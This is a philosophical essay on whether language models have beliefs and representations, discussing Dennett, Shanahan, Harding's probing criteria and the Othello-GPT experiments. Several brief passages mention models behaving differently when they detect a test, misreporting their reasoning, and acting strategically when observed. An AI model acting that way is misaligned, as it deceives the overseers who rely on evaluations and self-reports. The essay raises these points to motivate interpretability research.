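1. The network as a whole completes the acronym. A user might say that it knows how acronyms work and has decided to write one.
2. Three paths, one from each word, supply one letter each. No path has the whole acronym.
3. A feature labelled "say DAG" combines their results. It doesn't read any letters. It receives a number from each path, and becomes active if the total is high enough. To use invented figures, suppose that each path contributes 2 and the threshold is 5. Together they reach 6, and the feature turns on. If the last word were "Team", the total would be 4 and the feature would stay off.
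4. Each contribution is one number multiplied by another.

A set of kitchen scales could do the third job. Nothing at that level decides anything in the sense the user meant when saying that the network decided. Dennett would count this as a success, because an explanation of deciding leaves the hard part unexplained if it still includes something that decides.

Everyone knows from the start that a network's smallest parts are mechanical, whereas showing this for a brain is an achievement. The regress is therefore sure to end in a network, but the explanation could still fail in the middle, where a label may stand in for work that nobody has broken down. The acronym circuit has a gap of this sort. Its graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the network picks out "Digital" as the source of the next letter. Saying that the network "knows where to look" would attribute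 this unexplained step to a little man inside the network.

The number of parts in a network is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues discuss feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds more or fewer features depending on the experimenters' choices. They suggest that there may be no single correct way to divide up a network, since mechanisms contain further mechanisms and different divisions suit different purposes. Dennett can accept this because he wants a useful explanation, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks that a feature literally decides, because the number of deciders in a network would then seem to depend on the autoencoder's settings.

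The views give different verdicts on this circuit:

| View | The "say DAG" feature | The whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Bennett and Hacker | It raises the score of "DAG". No mental word applies in its ordinary sense. | Mental words are a manner of speaking, as with any computer. |
| Searle | It computes, which is not enough for a mind. | The same is true. |
| Dennett | It "sort of" decides, in a very thin sense. | It decides, if treating it as a decider predicts well what it does. |
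| Figdor | It decides only if a good model of human decisions also fits it. | The same test applies. |

### The network, the system and the character

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, considers it important to distinguish the bare network from the system built around it. He imagines a simple chatbot, BOT, that correctly tells Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The network inside it only produces likely continuations of text. Other software manages the turns of the conversation and puts an invisible introduction before Alice's question, describing BOT as a clever and knowledgeable agent. Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to confuse knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word with knowing where Burundi is. The network may also predict that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", although that prediction involves no fact about the world. He does accept that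 a network stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

According to Shanahan, it does make sense to ask whether the whole system, BOT, has beliefs. His answer is no, because BOT can't check what it says against the world or take full part in human practices of calling things true and false. Many current chatbots can search the web, run programs and revise an answer based on the results, so they come closer to meeting his conditions. His argument about the bare network is less convincing. He reasons that because the network models which words follow which, its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth. This inference resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. His other reason, that the network alone has no access to anything outside the text, doesn't depend on that inference.

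In later work with colleagues, Shanahan described chatbots as playing roles. One of their examples is a game of twenty questions. The chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and finally reveals what the object was. If the user has it generate the last answer again, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The character had an object in mind, but perhaps nothing in the network had settled on one. (A model that writes private notes before it answers could settle on one there.)

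On this account, the lying in Azaria and Mitchell's title may be done by a character the network plays. An actor who plays Iago knows that Desdemona is faithful while he tells Othello that she isn't. A perfect brain scan might detect this knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the actor was lying. Likewise, a probe might find that a network registers a statement as false while writing lines for a character who asserts it. Role play can still do real harm, as when an actor playing a con man actually steals the audience's money.

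Confusing a network with the character it plays would not be a mereological fallacy, because the network isn't part of the character. A layer is part of a network, and a network is part of a deployed system, but none of them is part of a pirate the system plays, just as an actor's brain is not part of Iago. Searle's objection that Bennett and Hacker had the wrong whole in mind is stronger here than it was against them.

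Researchers disagree about whether a character can have mental states of its own. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting companion a user seems to meet is an illusion, because only the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. Different data centres may process successive steps, and many models send their input through different sub-networks. In the usual design the route can change with every token, so if this breaks up a character, it does so within a single sentence. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. They think it emerges from the exchange between user and model, as each tries to predict the other, and can therefore survive a change of machine.

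Keeling and Street compare this with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Ascribing beliefs to the queen helps to predict the game, but they deny that she has a mind because the minds of the two players explain everything more simply. They think a chatbot's character may be different, and that its mental states may be indispensable for predicting the conversation. They present this view as plausible, not proven. Evidence from inside networks could count against it. If researchers found a stable body of knowledge that a network draws on whichever character it plays, the network would look more like Roberta and the character more like the queen.

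Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. He calls this entity a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, so that he can describe it without first settling whether it has a mind. A single network could support millions of these entities at once, which would share its weights but not their conversations. A researcher who edited the weights so that the network's outputs located the Eiffel Tower in Rome could change a quasi-belief in all of them, while steering the activations in one conversation would change it in only one.

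## Ascribing beliefs from patterns of behaviour

If beliefs belong to whole systems, perhaps no part of a system needs to be the belief, just as a car can be reliable without containing a reliability component. Several philosophers have held this view. If they are right, a researcher who searches inside a network for its belief that Paris is in France may be looking for the wrong kind of thing, even if it is correct to ascribe that belief to the network.

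### Thin ice and unknown languages

Gilbert Ryle held in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that believing something is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin skates warily, warns other people, agrees when they call it thin and imagines falling through. A disposition can exist without being displayed, as a glass is brittle even if nobody ever strikes it. Unlike brittleness, which is displayed in only one way, a belief about ice can be displayed in indefinitely many. On this view, we can establish what the skater believes without finding an inner sentence about ice.

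Beliefs are difficult to infer from behaviour because behaviour also depends on desires. A skater who believes the ice is thin will skate warily only if she also wants to stay dry. If she wants to fall into the water, she will head straight for the thin ice. Desires, too, lead to behaviour only in combination with beliefs, so an observer has to work out both at once.

Donald Davidson started from a similar problem. He imagined an interpreter among people whose language nobody has translated. She can see that a speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, but he does so because of what the sentence means and what he believes, and she knows neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which she assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. She should therefore take the sentence to mean that it is raining, since taking it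 to mean that it is snowing would attribute strange beliefs about the weather to him. Davidson thought that something whose beliefs came out mostly false on every interpretation would have no beliefs at all, because being wrong about the rain requires being right about many other things.

A chatbot is easy to interpret charitably because it writes in English and most of what it writes about capital cities is true. But Davidson also thought that the content of simple beliefs depends on what typically causes them, and that a thinker must respond to the same world as someone else. Rain affects a model trained only on text only through what people have written about it. A follower of Davidson could therefore understand everything a chatbot writes and still doubt that it believes any of it.

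### What makes a pattern real

Daniel Dennett put more weight on prediction and distinguished three ways to predict what a chess program will do. From the physical stance, one uses the voltages in the computer to work out what will appear on the screen, which is too slow to be practical. From the design stance, one assumes that the program works as its designers intended. Someone who knows that it always looks six moves ahead can predict that it will overlook a trap seven moves deep. From the intentional stance, one treats the program as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are. One can then predict that it will probably move its queen if the queen is under attack. This prediction requires no knowledge of the code, but it fails if the program has a bug.

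Dennett held, roughly, that something has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it. But useful assumptions can be false, as when sailors navigate by assuming that the stars sit on a sphere that turns around the Earth. Critics accused Dennett of making belief a fiction of the same kind, and he answered in "Real Patterns" (1991) with an argument about data compression.

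An invented example shows how the argument works. Researchers ask a model 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers depend on which city is Australia's capital, such as whether foreign ambassadors to Australia mostly live in Sydney. The model says yes about half the time. Writing down its answers one by one takes 1,000 bits. However, all but ten are the answers an otherwise well-informed person would give who thought that Sydney was the capital. The researchers can therefore send a colleague who has the questions a shorter message. The sentence "It believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia" has 51 characters, which at 5 bits each comes to about 250 bits. They also have to list the exceptions. Picking out one question in 1,000 takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With *k* exceptions, the message is shorter than the full record if

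$$250 + 10k < 1000,$$

which holds as long as there are fewer than 75. With ten exceptions it takes 350 bits.

By Dennett's criterion, a pattern in some data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full copy, even if nobody has thought of that description. The colleague must already know how a person with the belief would answer, but she can use the same knowledge to unpack any other ascription. The researchers also need to consider rival descriptions, such as "It answers yes whenever a question mentions Sydney". This one is just as short, and if it leaves only three exceptions, it is the better description and the answers are no reason to ascribe a belief. To tell the two apart, the researchers should include questions that mention Sydney but to which a believer would answer no, such as whether the parliament is a few hours' drive from Sydney.

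An interpreter can be wrong about what a network believes, unlike a novelist, who makes up what the characters believe. Saying that a network believes Melbourne is the capital would be a mistake if hundreds of its answers didn't fit. Someone who calculated every answer from the network's weights would get them all right but miss what the answers have in common. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) explains that Dennett contrasted his view with the "industrial strength Realism" of Jerry Fodor, for whom beliefs are discrete structures in the brain. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which have a definite location even though nobody can find one by taking an object apart. He accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other with fewer exceptions, and that there might then be no fact about which of them had found the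 real beliefs.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place within an hour. When a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. It would talk as well as a person, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, since the programmers had done all the thinking. If he is right, two systems can behave alike in every conversation while only one of them is intelligent, so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its replies.

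Nobody could build the machine, because even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, the user's first eighty words could go in 10⁸⁰ different ways, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block thought this was irrelevant, because a claim about what intelligence is should also hold for machines that nobody can build. Dennett was more interested in things that could exist, and anything real that converses this well must produce its replies more efficiently.

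Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply in *Going Whole Hog* that conversation is only evidence of a mind, and they don't claim that having a mind consists in behaving a certain way. If Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, he could conceivably be innocent, but that mere possibility doesn't make his guilt any less likely. Block's machine likewise shows only that the evidence could mislead. Cappelen and Dever think a sceptic has to identify something the machine lacks, argue that minds need it, and show that language models lack it too.

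This is a good answer to someone who has no particular reason for suspicion. But there often is a reason with language models, because they may have memorised the answers to some of the questions people test them on, and a model could be acting as a lookup table for those questions.

Interpretability can be useful even to someone who thinks that belief is entirely a matter of behaviour. Ascribing to a model the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital also means predicting how it would answer questions that nobody has asked. If its answers about parliament, embassies and the prime minister's house all depend on one shared mechanism, the pattern will probably continue, but it may not extend to new questions if each answer has a separate source. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal this. Researchers might discover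 it by finding the activations that distinguish tests from ordinary use and changing them. An interpretationist can treat all these mechanisms as evidence of what the whole system would do without calling any of them a belief.

### When an explanation in other terms debunks a belief

Shanahan uses Dennett's intentional stance to argue for caution. People say that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", which he considers harmless because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask the phone to try harder. The line is less clear with language models, because telling one to "think step by step", which is something like asking it to try harder, can improve its answers. Shanahan asks whether we still want to use the word "belief" once we learn how a system works, without assuming that there is a hidden fact about which systems "really" have beliefs.

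He didn't ascribe beliefs to the simple chatbot BOT, because it couldn't check what it said against the world. Access to the web partly answers that objection, but it doesn't address another of his worries, that a model that describes a photograph as a picture of a dog may be responding to the kennel beside the dog.

Other critics argue that next-word prediction explains everything a model does and leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for such an argument. Accepting the explanation based on prediction must mean rejecting the one based on beliefs, and the explanation based on prediction must be the better of the two.

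Explaining a model's behaviour by its beliefs often doesn't compete with explaining it by its mechanism, just as, for Sellars, an account of nerves doesn't compete with a theory of behaviour. Anyone who thinks matrix multiplication rules out beliefs in a model has to explain why neurons don't rule them out in people. Saying that a model predicts the next word also leaves open how it does so. A system could complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by reasoning or by remembering the phrase.

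Explaining a model's output as prediction assumes less, but that explanation would fit any output, so it gives very little indication of what the model will do next. The hypothesis that a model can track what people believe is more informative, because it predicts that the model will also pass new versions of a test it has passed.

Grzankowski and colleagues make an exception for reports of conscious experience, which a model could have picked up from its training text whether or not it had any feelings. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* extends the doubt to models' other claims about themselves. When Anthropic had a copy of Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, the model promised to deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The same reasoning need not undermine a model's belief that Paris is in France. People write that too, but copying their sentences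 would not by itself enable a model to work out consequences that nobody had written down. For the same reason, the answers about ambassadors are better evidence of a belief about Sydney than the sentence "I believe that Sydney is the capital" would be.

Critics also point out that models sometimes fail when a test changes slightly. A student who does well in one teacher's arithmetic tests and no better than chance in everyone else's probably hasn't learned arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", which makes the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make odd mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

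This reply becomes weaker each time a defender uses it. Someone who finds a new excuse for every failure is no longer predicting anything, which is the objection Grzankowski and colleagues raised against the other side. In Dennett's terms, every excuse makes the message longer. The excuse about "strawberry" is worth the added length because it also covers mistakes with the letters of many other words.

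Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that people may provisionally ascribe beliefs and desires to models, as long as they understand these in an undemanding way, but should be more careful about ascribing consciousness. On one of their undemanding accounts, which comes from Fodor, an inner state is a belief if it has the right content and causal role. They concede that this may be wrong about human belief, but say it would still pick out a real and simpler kind of mental state. They do little to show that this simpler kind is mental. Fodor's account requires an inner state, so on that account conversation alone could be evidence that a model has a belief but couldn't establish it.

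### Shallow concepts and degrees of belief

Whether some mental words apply to a system depends on how it works as well as on what it does. By some estimates, about 4 per cent of people report having no mental imagery, yet they do well at tasks such as mentally rotating a shape. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. In the terms of *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, imagery is a "deep" concept because it requires a particular mechanism. Belief and desire are relatively "shallow", so they are better candidates for ascription to a machine that works quite differently from a brain. But Dennett and Fodor disagree about whether belief is shallow, and everyday usage may not settle the question.

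The 2026 paper compares three frameworks. One treats models as mindless machines. Another treats them as mere role players, to whom people may ascribe beliefs as they do to characters in a play. The role-player framework explains the blue blazer well, but a character in a play makes sense because the actor has real intentions. If a model has no intentions, something else must explain why its character makes sense. Perhaps the model combines fragments of human writing. That explanation fits the erratic early models better than it fits assistants that keep to a goal, take in new information and work with other agents.

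The third framework treats models as minimal cognitive agents and lets belief vary along several dimensions, including how much a state responds to evidence, how widely the system uses it in inference and how much emotion accompanies it. A chess program's "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model's cover most of what people write about. Many of the beliefs a language model acquires in a conversation disappear when the conversation ends, however, and none need involve distress at being wrong. On this view, it would be more useful for researchers to ask which of these dimensions an experiment has measured than whether the model believes something.

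### Whether chatbots act, and whether to look inside

Beliefs and desires are supposed to lead to action. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), think that having them takes robust dispositions to act as well as internal representations. They ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. For example, saying that a chatbot haggling over a used car wants a low price explains very little unless it holds out for one however the seller words the offer. Goldstein and Levinstein find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They also think this question is mainly about the chatbot, whereas the question about representation is mainly about the network inside it.

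Cappelen and Dever are much more confident. They observe that ChatGPT answers questions and infer that it knows the answers, and so has beliefs. They also reason that answering is an action, that actions are evidence of intentions, and that intentions come with goals, and they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. These inferences are reasonable defaults that further evidence could overturn.

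Cappelen and Dever also argue that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine someone whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. She normally speaks using quick shortcuts, and the module checks and corrects these when the brain has spare capacity. She is following the rules, but a scientist who recorded her brain only while she spoke would find just the shortcuts. Other speakers could even do the checking, and then the rules wouldn't be in her head at all. They suggest that a model might similarly be reasoning logically even if no probe finds the steps.

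They argue that it isn't sufficient, using the example of a network that identifies animals. Researchers find the image that most strongly activates one part of the network, decide that it looks like a dog's snout and call that part a snout detector. But the image is only an arrangement of pixels, and the researchers supplied the label. Similarly, if a group of neurons arranged in the shape of Argentina fired whenever someone thought about Aristotle, this wouldn't show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

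Cappelen and Dever are right that labels need a defence, but so does their own starting point. The word "Madrid" on a screen is also an arrangement of pixels, and seeing it as an answer means taking it to be about Madrid. They say that people are excellent at detecting minds, but people acquired that ability among humans and other animals, not among machines trained on human writing. Data from inside a network can also be evidence of belief without being necessary or sufficient for it, just as fingerprints can be evidence of guilt. Cappelen and Dever themselves allow that such data, combined with philosophical argument, could support conclusions about thought.

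### Belief, acceptance and a guest with an allergy

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) criticise what they call the Common-Sense Methodology. A researcher who follows it lists the typical features of beliefs, desires and intentions, finds a state inside the network, and calls the state a belief if it fits the list for belief and neither of the others.

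Their main worry is that this method can't rule out alternatives to belief. One is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A host may believe that a cake contains no nuts and serve it to most of her guests, but for a guest with a severe allergy she acts as if it did contain them, even though her belief hasn't changed. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with what is at stake. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones could be detecting either belief or acceptance.

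Friedman and Duede propose to start from behaviour in many contexts. They regard conversation as a chatbot's environment, which researchers can vary by changing the model's training or standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model retains. In one experiment they describe, Geng and colleagues asked models questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. The models then debated the issue or read about it, and the researchers repeated the test. Both the stated opinions and the choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this shift matters to anyone deploying a model, even if the model has no beliefs. The experiment doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance, though, because a model might have adopted its opponent's view only for the rest of the conversation.

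Researchers can vary the context and read the activations at the same time. They could ask a model whether to serve a cake, first to ordinary guests and then to a guest with a nut allergy, and in another version add a label that lists almonds. Suppose the advice changes with the guest, but the output of a probe for "the cake contains nuts" changes only with the label. The probe has then found something that varies as a belief should, and the cautious advice looks like the result of acceptance rather than belief. If the probe's output also changes with the guest, it was premature to call the state a belief. Friedman and Duede say that designing a suitable dataset would be "a research task in itself", which suggests the work will be hard. Their argument counts only against relying on internal evidence from too few contexts.

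Researchers could often get the same result by asking the model. A sensible model would answer that the cake probably contains no nuts but isn't worth the risk. But Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models often misreport how they reach their answers, and that they may behave strategically when they detect that someone is observing them. Evidence from a model's internals is especially valuable in those cases, because further questioning could mislead researchers in the same way.

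Friedman and Duede's example of weakly electric fish also supports studying behaviour and mechanisms together. By watching the fish catch prey, scientists learned that prey produce narrow electrical signals, while the broad signals used in earlier experiments were mostly attempts at communication. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a mechanism that filters them. Friedman and Duede agree that work on mechanisms is worth pursuing, but deny that it provides the largest part of the explanation. They show that it can't provide all of it, but how much it provides will depend on the question.

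Friedman and Duede also discuss mindshaping, the view that people ascribe attitudes mainly to influence one another. A parent who says "You don't want to hurt your brother" may be teaching the child what to want as much as reporting what the child wants. Developers could tell a model that it values honesty and train it to act accordingly, much as Jones trained Dick in Sellars's story. Friedman and Duede have no objection, but they note that the model must be able to take up such norms, and that researchers would have to study its behaviour to find out whether it can. On this view, the sentence "The model values honesty" could be false when developers first use it and become true later. A probe that found nothing at the start would not show that the developers were wrong to say it. They could check afterwards whether the training had worked, for instance by seeing whether the model admits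 its mistakes in tasks where nobody has mentioned honesty.

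## What it takes for an activation to represent something

A researcher who says that a particular activation represents a sentence's subject as plural is making a claim about one internal state, and must explain what makes that state about the subject's grammatical number rather than about something else or nothing. Someone can ascribe beliefs to a chatbot because of how it behaves without saying what happens inside the network.

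### Features inside the network and features in the world

On a paper map of Toronto, the printed lines are the vehicle of the representation and the layout of the streets is its content. The lines may be blue and a millimetre wide, unlike the streets, and they don't change when the city closes a street. The vehicle, rather than the content, causes behaviour. A driver turns left because of the lines in front of her, even if the street they show no longer exists.

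Interpretability researchers use "feature" both for parts of a network and for what those parts represent. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something in the network. But they also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are outside the network. Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for properties such as the colour red, but sometimes for neurons or directions.

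What an activation represents and what part of the network carries that representation (its vehicle) are separate questions that can be confused. If part of a vision model is active whenever a photograph shows a dog, we can ask whether it represents dogs or only fluffy things, and also whether the vehicle is a single neuron or a combination of many. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that a trained network often matches a simple algorithm only after researchers rotate its activations, treating directions rather than neurons as the algorithm's variables. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, so there may be no single answer for the whole network.

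Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds that one activation vector carries no information by itself. A driver learns something from a warning light only because it is off at other times. For Harding, the vehicle is therefore the whole pattern of activations that a component produces across the inputs of a task. The same pattern can represent several things at once, such as whether a noun is singular or plural and the grammatical structure of the sentence around it.

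### What makes a state about one thing rather than another

On the simplest account, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Dretske defined information strictly. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a fire is 1. Others require only that a fire be more probable given the state than without it. *Use and usability* (2026) treats this as the least demanding of several concepts of representation, and points out that under it, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are.

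It also gives too much weight to what researchers can decode. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

Error is also hard to explain if a state represents whatever causes it. In an example from Millière and Buckner, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. On this view, the state represents "fly or bee", so a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake about what is there.

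A second account holds that a state's content depends on its causal connections to other states. On this view, a state means "plural" if plural subjects produce it and it leads, together with other states, to plural verbs and to "they" instead of "it". This helps explain how a state can represent a perpetual motion machine, even though no such machine could exist to cause it. But if every connection contributes to content, even a slight change to one connection during training changes the content of every state. And in a network that handles only text, the connections may never link its states to anything outside the text.

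On structural accounts, a whole system of states represents a whole domain only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in the domain, as the layout of a map mirrors that of a city. Such correspondences are easy to find. With a complicated enough key, the coffee stains on a table could serve as a map of Toronto's landmarks. Defenders therefore add that the system must use the correspondence and depend on it for its success. Even then, the system would fit any two domains with the same structure equally well.

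On the fourth account, a state represents what it is supposed to indicate, so it can be in error. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) explains "supposed to" by the function for which selection favoured the state. The frog's state helped earlier frogs catch flies, so it misfires when a bee sets it off. Selection doesn't settle whether the state represents flies, food or small, dark, moving things, because frogs that detected any of these would have eaten equally well. The account also makes content depend on history. If a computer happened to generate a trained network's weights at random, the copy would compute the same outputs, but its states would have no function and so would represent nothing.

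Nicholas Shea combines these ideas. On his theory, a state represents something if the state correlates with that thing or corresponds to it structurally, and this relation helps explain how the system performs a task that learning or evolution has stabilised. Harding uses this theory as her main example, though she wants her tests to be useful to people who hold other theories too.

### Three criteria and how to test them

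In Harding's set-up, a system $S$ performs a task $D$, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. For an input $s$, the earlier layers produce an activation vector $h(s)$, and the later layers turn it into an output. The pattern $h(D)$ contains the vectors for all the inputs. To ask whether it represents a property $Z$, such as the number of a sentence's subject, Harding proposes three criteria:

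- **Information:** $h(D)$ bears information about $Z$.
- **Use:** $S$ uses this information to perform $D$.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for $h(s)$ to misrepresent $Z$ for some input $s$.

Two invented networks, A and B, show how the tests work. Each continues sentences with "is" or "are", and half of the sentences have plural subjects. In both networks, a probe on a middle layer predicts with 96 per cent accuracy whether the subject of a new sentence is singular or plural.

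The probe is the test of information. The information that $h$ carries about $Z$ is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the number before anyone looks at the activations, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. With singular and plural equally common, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If the probe is always 96 per cent confident, and right 96 per cent of the time, this error is about 0.24 bits. So the activations carry at least 0.76 of the 1 bit.

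To test use, researchers try to remove the information. An ablation is a function $a$ that changes the activation vector so that

$$H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))$$

for every successful probe $g$ that is a plausible stand-in for how the later layers read the number. In other words, each of these probes becomes less certain. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. Harding counts the information as used if the output then gets worse in the way one would expect. A network that gave "is" 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent might now give each 50 per cent. If it switched to "was" and "were" in the old proportions, the ablation would have disturbed the tense and left the number alone.

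Network A still chooses the right verb after the ablation, so it has information about number at this layer but does not use it. This conclusion assumes that the ablation removed all of that information, and A could hold number in a second form that the probe missed. The researchers should therefore train new probes on the ablated activations. If those probes also fail to recover number and A still chooses the right verb, then A does not use the information at this layer.

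When the researchers steer network B's activations towards "singular" after "The dogs", B writes "is". When they steer them towards "plural" after "The dog", it writes "are". The outputs of probes for tense and topic hardly change. This is good evidence that B uses the information about number.

B also makes a mistake. After "The keys to the cabinet" it writes "is", and the probe reads "singular". To find out whether the state is to blame, the researchers move it towards the truth, so that

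$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_Z(s) \,\|\, g(h(s))\big).$$

Here $p_Z(s)$ is the correct answer, which gives "plural" a probability of 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the probe's output is from it. If the probe's probability for "plural" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, this distance falls from about 3.3 bits to 0.15. When B then writes "are", the original state misrepresented the subject by Harding's test. If the probe had output "plural" from the start, the mistake would have arisen later, when B produced the verb.

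A critic could still say that the state was right, because it may represent the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet", while B follows a bad rule. The researchers can check this with more sentences in which another noun comes between the subject and the verb. If the state nearly always matches the number of the nearer noun, the critic's description is better. If it usually matches the subject's number, it makes more sense to call the exceptions errors. Someone who explains content by function might say that the state is supposed to indicate the subject's number even if it often fails to, because training rewarded agreement with the subject. The experiments can't settle that disagreement, which is about what content is.

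### Doing the work of a representation

The wire between a light switch and a lamp passes all three tests. Whether it is live depends on the position of the switch, so it carries information about the switch. If someone cuts it, the lamp stops responding to the switch. After a short circuit, it can be live while the switch is off, and correcting this makes the lamp match the switch again. Yet saying that the wire represents the switch as on adds nothing to our understanding of the lamp.

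William Ramsey has long made this kind of complaint about cognitive science. He asks what a state does that only a representation could do, because many states that theorists call representations only pass on a causal effect. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes his remark that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Harding partly answers the complaint by offering her criteria as building blocks for a theory, without claiming that anything that meets them is a representation.

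On Yetman's account, a system represents something if four conditions hold: an internal state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind this behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. In Yetman's example, taken from Shea, a squirrel reaches a bird feeder by whatever route is available. If we suppose that the squirrel represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers all the routes, whereas an explanation in terms of its muscles and nerves would be different for each. Calling the lamp's wire a representation doesn't unify explanations in this way, because the fact that the wire is live already explains everything the lamp does.

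Yetman doesn't require the behaviour to succeed. Someone who always holds a map of Toronto upside down will keep getting lost but is still using a map. *Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding ties each representation to a task, which makes claims about representation less general. For example, Harding's tests show that Network B represents number when it chooses verbs. If steering the same state also changed "it" to "they" in the next sentence, the researchers could say that B represents number, without specifying a task, and they would have a better answer to Ramsey.

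### A network that keeps track of a board

The best-known experiments on representation in a transformer use the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing tiles that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's tiles. The trapped tiles then flip over, so a single move can change squares all over the board.

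In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". As *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses, nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to output legal moves with high probability. It still did well when Li and colleagues left large parts of the tree of possible games out of its training data, so it wasn't just repeating games from that data.

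They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the activations alone. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein explain why this wasn't enough to show that the activations represented the board. The activations might have recorded only the list of moves, and a probe that had learned the rules during training could have computed the board from that list.

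The intervention by Li and colleagues matters because changing a tile in the activations led the network to make moves that suited the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells the result as a story. Something outside the players' window calls out legal moves, and the players discover that it has arranged two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches their game. They conclude that it must be keeping track of the board. In this story, the intervention is like swapping one seed and hearing the calls change.

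Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, which, unlike an ordinary probe, doesn't rely on labelled examples. They also found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network or one probe. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites evidence that even a transformer with one layer and one attention head represents the board to some extent. It describes the full model as first updating the board and then using it to find legal moves.

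Millière and Buckner cite research in which Othello-GPT seems to rely on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. There is also no evidence that it plays out future moves on its internal board to find a winning line. These findings count against saying that the network has a complete and consistent model of Othello, but they are compatible with saying that it represents a tile on a given square, since a messy set of rules can produce a state that does so.

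### Black and white, mine and theirs

The probes with the 1.7 per cent error were non-linear probes, which are themselves small neural networks. Simple linear probes did much worse at telling black from white, which suggested that Othello-GPT stored the board in some complicated form. Neel Nanda and colleagues then labelled tiles as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes could read the board very well.

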